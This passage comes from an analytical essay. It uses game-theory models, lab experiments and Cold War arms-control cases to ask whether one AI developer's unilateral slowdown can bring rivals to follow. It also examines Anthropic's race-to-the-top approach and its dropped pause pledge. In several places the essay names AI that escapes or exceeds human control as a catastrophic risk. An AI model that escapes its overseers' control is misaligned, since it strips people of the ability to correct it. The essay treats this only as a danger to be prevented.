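The 75% is also an assumption, not an estimate of the real danger. Gan takes it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the top of a range. In another version that starts at 25%, a common rule lowers the probability to 3.8%. Gan does not calculate the effect of one lab's restraint in that version, but the same arithmetic gives about 18.5% if the rivals do not respond. The reduction from one lab's restraint would again be a little under a third of the reduction from a common rule.

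These cuts are also much larger than anything a leading developer has announced. A research share of 10% would delay the restrained lab by about ten months. If one lab arrived six weeks late, the racing hurdle of 8.3% implies that cumulative hazard would fall by about 0.04, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 74%.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold rises steadily as people learn how to make AI safe, but more slowly than the firms can develop AI. If the more capable firm's AI is above the threshold, a disaster may happen, and the further above it is, the greater the hazard may be. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

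A firm is racing if it develops AI as fast as it can, and pacing if it keeps level with the safety threshold. Whether firms race or pace depends on three quantities:

- *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed
- α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow as its own AI improves
- β is the rate at which they shrink as its rival's AI improves.

Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − *g* to the speed of development. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If only one races, its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these gains with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard. The table uses their example values of 0.5 for *g*, 2 for α and 1 for β.

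| Effective hazard | What the firms do | Does slowing down pay against a rival that always races? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race | No |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects | No |
| Above 1 | Both can pace, and a race between firms that never slow down is not stable | Yes, for a leader that slows down briefly |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which one firm has a small lead and its AI is exactly at the safety threshold. The leader slows to the pace of the threshold while its rival catches up. If the rival then does the same, both stay safe. If the rival always races, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start.

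A rival that speeds up after the leader slows down may still cooperate later. In the outcome where both firms end up slowing down, the follower races until it has caught up. If the leader's pause is shorter than its lead, the pause ends before anyone can see whether the follower will slow down once it catches up.

The middle range is also where restraint most needs to be conditional. If one firm paced no matter what its rival did, the rival would do better to race, because the extra profit from being ahead would outweigh the danger. Pacing lasts only because each firm expects that if it races, the other will too. Above the upper limit this threat is unnecessary, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm whose rival will never race.

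Starting early also helps. If the leader's AI is already far above the safety threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up and would be exposed to danger in the meantime. This is a problem for the surgical pause, which is designed to come late.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. If two firms are equally capable and one stops, the other's AI is still as far above the safety threshold as if both had raced, so stopping removes no danger unless the rival responds. In Gan's model, the hazard adds up across labs, so a lab that stops removes nearly all of its own share even if its rivals continue.

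Each assumption suits a different danger. Theft, misuse and accidents can happen at any developer, so the total risk is roughly the sum of the risks at each one. The risk of losing control of the most capable AI in existence depends mainly on how advanced that AI is, so a developer that stops alone does much less to reduce it.

### If the rival is certain to race

Restraint looks least attractive when a rival will race whatever happens. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine this situation among countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. They start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assign, then change them in three steps.

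| Payoff to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows show prisoner's dilemmas. The dangers in the second row include nuclear instability, misuse and AI that escapes human control. The third row allows for the loser staying close behind, stealing the winner's models or sabotaging its data centres. Racing alone is then no better than holding back together. In the last row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the benefits of working together on safety, which makes the game a stag hunt.

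They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size. Taken literally, the payoffs in the last row imply that a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same.

In every row, a country whose rival races gets a higher payoff by racing too. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not conclude that it should race, because human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, the payoff when both race should be below 0, and holding back would be the best response even to a rival that is certain to race. The first two rows would then become games of chicken, and in the last row holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

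They also doubt that any rival is certain to race. Racing makes a country's opponent more likely to race too, and holding back may change how likely the opponent thinks mutual restraint is. They argue that there was no full race to AGI in mid-2025, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, staff still moved between leading labs and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. This evidence is mainly about countries, so it is a poor guide to whether one American company would slow down if another did.

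In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) takes the opposite view, that racing is a developer's best choice whatever others do and that restraint gets harder as the number of players grows. Both papers assign payoffs by judgement, so neither can establish which game AI developers are playing.

### Prizes, the number of labs and safety work

The labs in Gan's model race faster when a head start matters more. If it matters half as much, the labs cut their research share from 50% to 8% without any agreement, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If it matters twice as much, they raise their research share to 95%, the most the model allows, and the probability rises to 81%. A developer that holds back therefore gives up less in a market where customers can easily switch to a better model that arrives later, and gives up the most if the first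 developer to arrive keeps its advantage for good.

The number of labs has a similar effect. Two labs choose a research share of 11%, three choose 50%, and four choose 95%. These figures assume that the number of labs doesn't change the total hazard at a given speed. With more labs, each bears a smaller share of the damage it risks and has more rivals to take the prize from. The prize must also be larger before a small cut by one lab makes the others slow down. A developer that holds back alone in a crowded industry should therefore expect less help from its rivals.

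Gan's treatment of safety work probably makes restraint look less useful than it could be. The restrained lab gives the computing power it saves to its customers, but it could instead use that power for safety research and publish the results. Rivals would use some of the added safety to go faster, though. When Gan makes safety research 25% more productive for everyone, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed. But the labs raise their research share to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

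Spillover can also work against a developer that holds back alone, once rivals can change their effort. Gan considers an extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability research at once. No lab can get ahead, so all of them slow to the pace a common rule would set. But since only their average effort matters, the others can make up for any further cut by one lab. Spillover made a lone pause more effective in the earlier arithmetic only because that arithmetic held rivals' effort fixed.

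### What rivals can see

A rival cannot respond to restraint that it does not notice. Secret restraint would still lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 61% in Gan's model, because the restrained lab removes its own hazard, but it would achieve nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's model if one of two evenly matched firms practiced it.

Secrecy also makes it easier to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose new models stay hidden for a fixed time before release. If a firm that has been pacing starts to race, its rival finds out only after this delay, when it is too far behind to catch up. Joint pacing is possible at any delay if the hazard is high, only at short enough delays if the hazard is in the middle range, and at no delay if it is low.

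The longest delay that firms can tolerate rises quickly with the danger. With the example values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, the formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. Firms can therefore tolerate about seven times as much secrecy when the hazard is 50% higher. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors working inside a company, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

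Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that information makes a race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows every team's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions.

The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. They learn how close the race is but cannot respond to a rival that cuts corners. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see what a rival does and respond, so each has a reason not to cheat. A developer that wants its restraint to influence others should therefore let them verify what it is holding back, but it has less reason to publish exactly how capable its unreleased models are. In practice, it is hard to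 allow verification without disclosing capability, because evidence that a company has stopped at a certain level of capability also reveals that level.

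## How a first step can bring others to follow

Most of the games described so far assume that each player knows what the others want. In practice, a developer cannot be sure whether a rival would join a slowdown or take advantage of it, so two developers may race even though both would rather slow down. A developer that holds back first can show that it is willing to slow down. It may also convince others that the danger is real, because companies do not usually give up revenue without a reason. If employees, customers or governments then reward restraint, rivals may come to want it too.

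### When restraint is a credible signal

A costly signal is an act that shows an actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would not find it worthwhile. Suppose a developer's rivals can't tell whether it is careful, meaning it would slow down if they did, or a racer, meaning it would use their slowdown to get ahead. Holding back shows that the developer is careful if the loss from doing so is greater than what a racer would gain by passing as careful, but no greater than what a careful developer would gain by being trusted.

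For example, suppose that trust is worth 10 to a careful developer and 4 to a racer. If pausing means losing 2, a pause doesn't show which kind of developer is making it, because either would accept that loss. If it means losing 6, a pause is convincing evidence of care, because a racer wouldn't make it. If it means losing 12, neither will pause.

A developer that intends to race may gain as much from being trusted as a careful developer does, because a trusting rival is easy to overtake. Restraint can still signal that a developer is careful if a racer would lose more by holding back than a careful developer would. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea in a model of two countries that distrust each other, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains and tests.

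The countries play two rounds, and in each round they choose at the same time whether to hold back or press on. A careful player gets 2 if both hold back and 1 if it presses on alone, while a racer gets the reverse. Either type gets −1 for holding back alone and 0 if both press on. A careful player therefore has the preferences of a stag hunt, and a racer has those of a prisoner's dilemma. The first round's payoffs are multiplied by α, the stakes of the first step. If α is 0.2, the first round matters a fifth as much as the second.

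Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is careful rather than a racer. Suppose also that careful players hold back in the first round and take a partner's restraint as proof that the partner is careful too. With a careful partner, a careful player that holds back gets 2α now and 2 later, while a racer that also holds back gets α now and 2 later. Either one loses α if its partner is a racer. The table shows the expected payoffs.

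| Stakes of the first step (α) | Careful player holds back | Careful player presses on | Racer holds back | Racer presses on | Who wants to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 | Both types |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Only the careful player |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 | Neither type |

When the stakes in the first round are low, a racer gives up little by holding back and can cheat in the second, so restraint doesn't show whether a player is careful. When the stakes are high, even a careful player is too afraid of being exploited to go first. At stakes in between, only a careful player holds back, so others can tell it apart from a racer.

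If *t* is the chance that the other player is careful, these payoffs imply that the signal works when α is between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), as long as *t* is below one half. Because this range always exists, Kydd concludes that two careful countries can find a suitable first step however much they distrust each other. But the range shrinks quickly as *t* falls, from 0.67 to 2 when *t* is one third to only 0.20 to 0.25 when *t* is one tenth. A developer facing a very suspicious rival would have to judge the size of its first step almost exactly.

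Anthropic's six-week delay is a fairly weak signal by this standard, because it postpones only pretraining. A racer might accept the same delay in return for a better reputation with regulators and recruits. A six-month pause would be much more convincing, but Anthropic would probably lose its lead over other American developers.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for money. In each game, the experimenters paired the players at random, gave each one the payoffs of a careful player or a racer, and told them only the probability that their partner was careful (one third, one half or two thirds). The first-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2. After seeing their partner's first move, the players guessed the partner's type and said how sure they were.

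As the model predicts, holding back was stronger evidence that a player was careful when the stakes were higher. Careful players made up less than 60% of those who held back at stakes of 0.2, but nearly 85% at stakes of 2. However, fewer careful players held back at the highest stakes, so pairs of careful players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

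Careful pairs still cooperated much less than the model predicts. When the chance of a careful partner was one third, 60% to 80% of them failed to cooperate in the second round even at intermediate stakes. The model predicts that all of them would cooperate at stakes of 0.8 or 1. Two companies that both want to slow down might therefore keep racing even after one takes a well-chosen first step.

### Osgood's scheme of small steps

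In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to build trust through many small steps. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One country takes a small step to reduce tension and invites its opponent to do something similar. If the opponent does, the first country takes a larger step.

Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, gives ten rules for the country that goes first:

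1. Keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against a nuclear attack.
2. Keep enough conventional forces to answer a conventional attack, and begin in the regions where tension is lowest.
3. Fit the risk of each step to the opponent's response. If it reciprocates, take larger steps. If it does not, continue with steps of about the same size.
4. Vary the kind and place of the steps, so that no single area becomes weak and the opponent has several ways to respond.
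5. Make clear that the aim is to reduce tension, and do not mix these steps with threats, because each makes the other less believable.
6. Announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy, and do not start with a large, sudden one, which may look like weakness.
7. Invite the opponent to reciprocate, but let it choose how. A precise demand would imply a threat.
8. Carry out each step on schedule, whether or not the opponent has promised anything.
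9. Continue for a considerable time, even if the opponent does not respond.
10. Make each step as clear and as easy to verify as possible.

Under these rules, the country takes each step unilaterally, without a promise in return, but whether the steps grow depends on how the opponent responds. An opponent that takes advantage of one step gains little and does not get a larger one. Osgood also thought that an opponent's own voluntary response would do more to make it conciliatory than anything done to it, so he preferred inviting a response to demanding one.

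Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from the American north-west, quotes a rule from the 1962 version that is missing from the ten above: the opponent should not be able to predict the kind, place or time of a step before its announcement. Sarah Bidgood, a nuclear nonproliferation researcher, notes that Osgood's later lists put much more emphasis on protecting the country that goes first.

That protection makes the steps safer but also easier to imitate. In Kydd's model, a hostile player cooperates while the stakes are low and waits for a better opportunity. Bidgood cites a similar objection from Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, that nothing in Osgood's scheme ensures an opponent that reciprocates small steps will remain trustworthy when the stakes, and the temptation to cheat, are higher. Osgood relied on persistence, but a patient racer can also keep cooperating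 until the stakes rise.

In *Unilateral Initiatives*, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz raised a different objection in the 1960s. He thought supporters of unilateral steps treated the Cold War as a product of fear, when national interests were also in conflict. Workers in arms factories, for example, depended on the Cold War for their jobs and might be more frightened by disarmament than by the arms race. His objection applies strongly to AI companies. Two companies that want the same customers will still compete for them, even if a first step corrects what each believes about the other.

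### Experiments with conciliatory opponents

Psychologists tested Osgood's ideas with repeated games of prisoner's dilemma. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals each play 30 rounds against what they took to be another person. In fact, the opponent followed one of four programmes:

- a version of GRIT, which stated its general intention, announced its choices honestly and sometimes retaliated when exploited
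- a competitive strategy, which used its announcements to deceive
- tit for tat, which copied the subject's previous choice and said nothing
- a control strategy, which cooperated half the time.

GRIT drew more cooperation than the other three programmes from both groups and individuals. In the last ten rounds, every opponent cooperated each time without announcing it, and by the end the difference in cooperation between the programmes had disappeared. This suggests that honest announcements help cooperation start, but people will also respond to consistent cooperation without announcements if it lasts long enough.

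The wording of an offer matters too. In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981), 48 people played 30 rounds with a simulated partner that cooperated in half of the first ten rounds and all of the last ten. After the tenth round, some subjects received a handwritten note saying the partner would cooperate because this would earn both of them the most points. Others received a note saying the partner would cooperate if they did, and a third group received no note.

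Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one increased it more. The difference was greatest in the last ten rounds, when the partner always cooperated and was easiest to exploit. An offer to cooperate only if the other side does gives the other side less evidence of good intentions, though it may seem safer. Anthropic's position in June 2026, when it expected to slow down if it could verify that others were doing so, resembles the conditional note, while its delay in November resembles the unconditional one.

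These experiments are a weak guide to a race between companies. The subjects played for low stakes, and a subject whose partner exploited them in one round could recover in the next. A company that loses its lead may not get a second chance. The programmed partners also became fully cooperative whatever the subjects did, which no company could sustain for long.

Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion, however. *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (Patchen, 1987) reviewed experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between countries. It found, in both the experiments and the studies of countries, that reciprocity usually wins an opponent's cooperation if it includes unilateral steps to break a deadlock. A country following this policy still answers hostile acts in kind, so the finding gives little support to restraint that continues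 whatever the opponent does.

### Four first steps in arms control

Nuclear powers took some of the best-known first steps. In the four cases below, the country that went first gave up different things and got very different responses.

| First step | What the country gave up | Was it conditional? | What the other side did | What else may explain the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US halt to nuclear tests in the atmosphere, June 1963 | Tests that it was not then carrying out | Yes, on other countries not testing | Signed a treaty banning all but underground tests | Both sides had already agreed to hold talks |
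| US renunciation of biological weapons, November 1969 | Weapons of doubtful military value | No | Signed a convention, then expanded a secret programme | Britain had already proposed a convention |
| Soviet halt to all nuclear tests, August 1985 to February 1987 | About 18 months of testing | Only after the first five months | Kept testing | The US government wanted to develop new weapons |
| US withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, September 1991 | Thousands of deployed weapons | No | Announced similar withdrawals eight days later | Both sides feared losing control of Soviet weapons |

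#### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Five days later, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and said he had ordered a halt to production of strategic bombers. In August, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

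Osgood saw these events as a real-world test of his strategy. He wrote that each side reciprocated most of the other's steps, in rough proportion to their importance, and that the Soviets called this "the policy of mutual example". The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), by the arms control scholar Matthew Bunn, adds that both sides also cut their military budgets, production of material for nuclear weapons, and troops in Central Europe. Some of these steps came after Kennedy's death.

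But Kennedy had given up very little. The United States had not tested in the atmosphere since November 1962, and it could continue testing underground. In the same speech, he announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban. The Cuban missile crisis, eight months earlier, had given both leaders a strong reason to reduce tension. Horowitz credits the Soviet Union with urging the ban first. The speech probably helped the two sides conclude an agreement they already wanted, and there is less reason to think it persuaded a reluctant opponent.

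It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood's scheme. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew the book. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he had heard of GRIT only recently and that Kennedy had planned no steps beyond the speech. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, once as a gift from a man in Michigan, which shows that it reached the White House but not that it influenced policy.

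The exchange of steps slowed in the autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, thought the exchange had worked too well. The Soviet side began proposing its own steps, and the US government had to match them or spoil the new mood. West Germany objected, and an election was approaching. A rival may likewise ask a developer that goes first for more restraint than the developer intended.

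#### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited research on them to defence and ordered existing stocks destroyed. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins. He did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same first.

When Nixon renounced biological weapons, the Soviet government was insisting that any treaty ban chemical and biological weapons together. It dropped this demand in March 1971, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Nixon's decision probably helped, because the United States no longer had an arsenal to protect in the talks. But Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons before Nixon acted.

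The Soviet Union then broke the convention on a huge scale. Its new organisation, Biopreparat, developed biological weapons behind a civilian front. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that an offensive programme had existed.

Nixon's decision did not build trust, partly because the United States gave up little by making it. His advisers considered biological weapons unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that poorer countries would copy them. A hostile government might have given them up for the same reasons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and thought the American programme had simply become more secret. The convention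 had no inspections that could have corrected this belief or exposed the Soviet programme.

The Soviet Union secretly kept developing biological weapons after it signed the 1972 convention banning them. Nixon's earlier decision to renounce these weapons was still worthwhile for the United States if they were as useless as his advisers thought. Soviet cheating would have done more harm if the United States had relied on the convention and neglected its defences. An AI company that promised to match a rival's pause could cheat in a similar way, by continuing to train a model in secret.

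#### The Soviet halt to nuclear tests

In July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a halt to all Soviet nuclear tests starting on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. It would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. He extended it several times even though the United States did not join.

Gorbachev's halt followed several of Osgood's rules. He announced it in advance, invited a response and continued for a long time without one. He also gave up more than Kennedy had, because his halt covered underground tests. The United States still carried out more than 20 tests during the Soviet halt. The Reagan administration called the halt propaganda, said the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests, and argued that the United States needed to test its weapons to keep them reliable and develop new ones. The Soviet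 Union resumed testing after an American test in February 1987.

The halt had more effect on people outside the US administration. In 1986, Soviet scientists let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. This weakened the argument that nobody could verify a test ban. That August, the House of Representatives voted to stop most American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also held back, but it dropped the measure before a summit in October.

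In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another halt to Soviet nuclear testing, for one year, and this time Congress imposed a halt on American testing the following year. The two Soviet halts were similar, but the Cold War had ended between them. The United States' willingness to stop mattered more than the design of the Soviet first step.

#### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the cuts conditional on its agreement. On 5 October, Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals and added a cut of 700,000 troops. Together, they took thousands of nuclear weapons out of service. START, the treaty on long-range weapons signed that July,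 had taken nine years to negotiate.

Bidgood counts this as a use of GRIT, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. A failed coup in August had alarmed both leaders by showing that the Soviet government might lose control of its weapons. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, had dissolved, so most of the countries that American short-range weapons in West Germany could reach were no longer enemies. Both sides already had good reasons to give up these weapons. Their situation resembled a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too, and Bush's announcement helped them move together without a long negotiation.

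Without a treaty, neither side could inspect what the other did. The United States later accused Russia of failing to complete its withdrawals. Developers that informally matched one another's pauses could act just as quickly, but they would also be unable to inspect what the others did.

#### How far the cases can be trusted

People tend to remember first steps that worked, so these cases make first steps look more effective than they are. If governments took 20 such steps and rivals matched three, historians might write about all three successes but only one or two of the failures. One lesser-known first step that failed was the Soviet Union's halt to nuclear tests in March 1958. The United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. All three began an informal halt in November, which the Soviet Union broke in 1961.

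Leaders also often choose to go first when they expect a good response. Kennedy knew that talks were about to begin, and Bush spoke to Gorbachev by phone before making his announcement. A rival that follows may have been about to act anyway. The cases show that first steps can speed up restraint that both sides want, but they provide much less evidence that a first step can change the mind of a government determined to continue.

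### The race to the top

Amodei relies on a shared market for staff and customers, which Cold War governments did not have. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company adopts responsible practices, and competition makes others adopt them too. Amodei says this means showing that a practice is possible and putting rivals at a disadvantage if they do without it, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

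Hiring is his main example. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes safety methods, which makes them easier to copy, and detailed risk analyses, which help the public judge AI companies.

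Amodei does not name the practices or the companies that changed, so outsiders cannot check how large the effect is. Thezvi thinks the effect is usually good but sees a possible flaw. Anthropic's job candidates have to fit its culture, so they may praise a practice because they think the company wants them to. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

Competition for staff is also more likely to spread cheap practices than expensive ones. Suppose a rival loses recruits worth $15 million a year because it does not publish risk reports. If publishing them costs $10 million a year, it will start. But it will not pause for three months to avoid the same loss if the pause would cost it $1 billion in sales. A pause could spread this way only if many employees refused to work for companies that did not join, or if large customers left those companies.

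The other difficulty, which Amodei accepts, is that a company that leads to set an example also speeds up the field. But he adds that the race to the top still works, less powerfully, for a company that is behind. The benefit of leading is therefore only the extra influence it brings. Suppose a company could persuade its rivals to remove 0.5 percentage points of annual hazard from second place, or 0.8 from the lead. If its effort to lead adds more than 0.3 points by making everyone go faster, it would do more good from second place.

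Someone who thinks Anthropic's safety practices are nearly good enough may accept the extra speed to spread them. Thezvi objects that rivals copy the speed too, and considers the practices far from adequate.

### A lone pause as a warning

A company that pauses can set an example without speeding up its rivals. After Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a lone pause would achieve little, some critics replied that it had overlooked how a pause would affect governments and the public. They proposed that Anthropic stop improving its models for about three months and put all its resources into safety. Anthropic would also let outsiders verify the pause, warn publicly that someone might accidentally create an uncontrollable AI, and ask other companies to join.

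The critics expected a pause to put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had both said roughly that they would stop if others did. Such statements are easy to make, so by themselves they are poor evidence of what a company would do. But a verified pause by a rival would test them, because a company that continued would have to explain why. The critics thought Meta, xAI and Chinese developers were less likely to join but could not catch up much in three months.

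The critics also hoped a pause would alarm politicians into regulating. Their main evidence was the reaction to Mythos, a model Anthropic had initially withheld from general release. Afterwards, Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, called for a German AI safety institute. They thought the decision to withhold the model caused as much of the concern as its hacking ability did. The two causes are hard to separate, because Anthropic would have had no reason to withhold a weaker model.

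Withholding a model is also an ambiguous signal, because the company may be worried or may be advertising how powerful its products are before it sells shares. The critics noted that Anthropic had apparently benefited from earlier decisions that seemed likely to reduce its revenue, such as refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. If restraint is good for business, a company has less to lose by holding back, but its restraint is weaker evidence that it believes the technology is dangerous. Pausing all work on better models would be stronger evidence because it would be more expensive.

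Another objection was that a lone pause is irreversible, can happen only once and is very unlikely to lead to a global pause. Even a small chance of success may justify the attempt, depending on what happens if it fails. Suppose a pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points if it led to a common rule, and raise it by 2 points if nobody followed. The pause would be worth attempting if the chance of success were above about 9%. If failure also ruined a later, better-timed attempt, raising the probability of catastrophe by 5 points instead of 2, the chance of success would have to be above 20%.

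The claim that rivals could not catch up in three months is doubtful, because a pause that long might use up Anthropic's whole lead over other American companies. The critics answered this too, arguing that if making AI safe is fairly easy, whoever leads will do it, since no company wants to lose control of its own AI, and that if it is very hard, Anthropic would fail as well. This argument leaves out the cases in between, where it matters most who leads because a careful developer would succeed and a careless one would not.

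Osgood would probably have advised against starting with such a large step. Anthropic's conduct since September 2026 is closer to his scheme. The company first committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Anthropic then took a larger step in November by delaying its next model. If rivals match the delay, Anthropic could risk a longer one.

But Osgood designed his method for two opponents. With several frontier developers, each may wait for the others, and one that refuses to respond can discourage the rest. The method also needs time for each side to watch the other and respond, and AI may advance too fast for a long series of small steps. The length of the tasks that AI can complete currently doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a year of exchanges.

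A warning to governments avoids some of these problems, because a government can impose a common rule on developers that do not trust one another. But the warning could backfire, since a government that hears of a dangerously capable model may want to have it before its enemies do. The government's response depends largely on which danger the company gives as its reason for stopping. A model that is very good at hacking is useful to whoever controls it, but a government has much less reason to want a model that nobody can control.

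## Credibility: whether a developer can bind itself

A developer that holds back today may not do so next year, when stopping would be more expensive. Rivals and governments therefore have to judge whether its promises will last. The developer faces a commitment problem, which is the difficulty of making others believe a promise that one will later have reason to break.

### How the problem arises

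For an AI developer, the problem develops in three stages:

1. The developer promises to stop if its models reach a danger line before its safeguards are ready. The line is years away, so the promise costs almost nothing, but it already helps the company recruit staff and reassure governments.
2. A model comes close to the line. The safeguards are not ready, and rivals are a few months behind.
3. The developer can now gain by redefining the line. It may decide that the model falls just short, that weaker safeguards are enough, or that the line was in the wrong place.

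Suppose that continuing is worth $10 billion to the developer at the second stage, and that breaking its promise to stop would cost it $2 billion in lost trust. The developer will continue, and anyone who can estimate these figures at the first stage will expect it to. The promise is believable only if breaking it would cost more than $10 billion, or if the developer cannot by itself change the limit it promised to keep.

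A developer's promise to stop is harder to keep when rivals doubt it. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 37% likely to do the same. If rivals see only a 20% chance that the developer will stop, they will race, and they will be close behind when it reaches the point where it promised to stop, so it will have more to lose by stopping. A government that doubts the promise may pass a law instead, while a government that believes the promise may delay a law that turns out to be needed.

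A developer may sincerely promise restraint and later conclude, just as sincerely, that the world is safer if it continues development. Outsiders cannot easily tell this conclusion from an excuse, and the developer's own staff may not be able to either.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that a model would need once it had certain dangerous abilities. According to the original pledge, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

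The pledge always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

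Anthropic reached one threshold without needing to pause. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 protections, which are meant mainly to stop people with modest expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. That month it also amended the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders (Anthropic 2026, list of past versions). The company called this a minor revision, but it relaxed a requirement that was about to apply.

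The next lines called for protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, which was much harder. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy and is married to Anthropic's president, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross these lines within two years. He saw no plausible way to provide such protection in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

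Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready at a danger line | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | No general duty to pause |
| If rivals have weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic starts from a lower level and goes higher only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
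| Protection of weights from state-backed hackers | A requirement at a later safety level, never clearly defined | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

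### The condition about a lead

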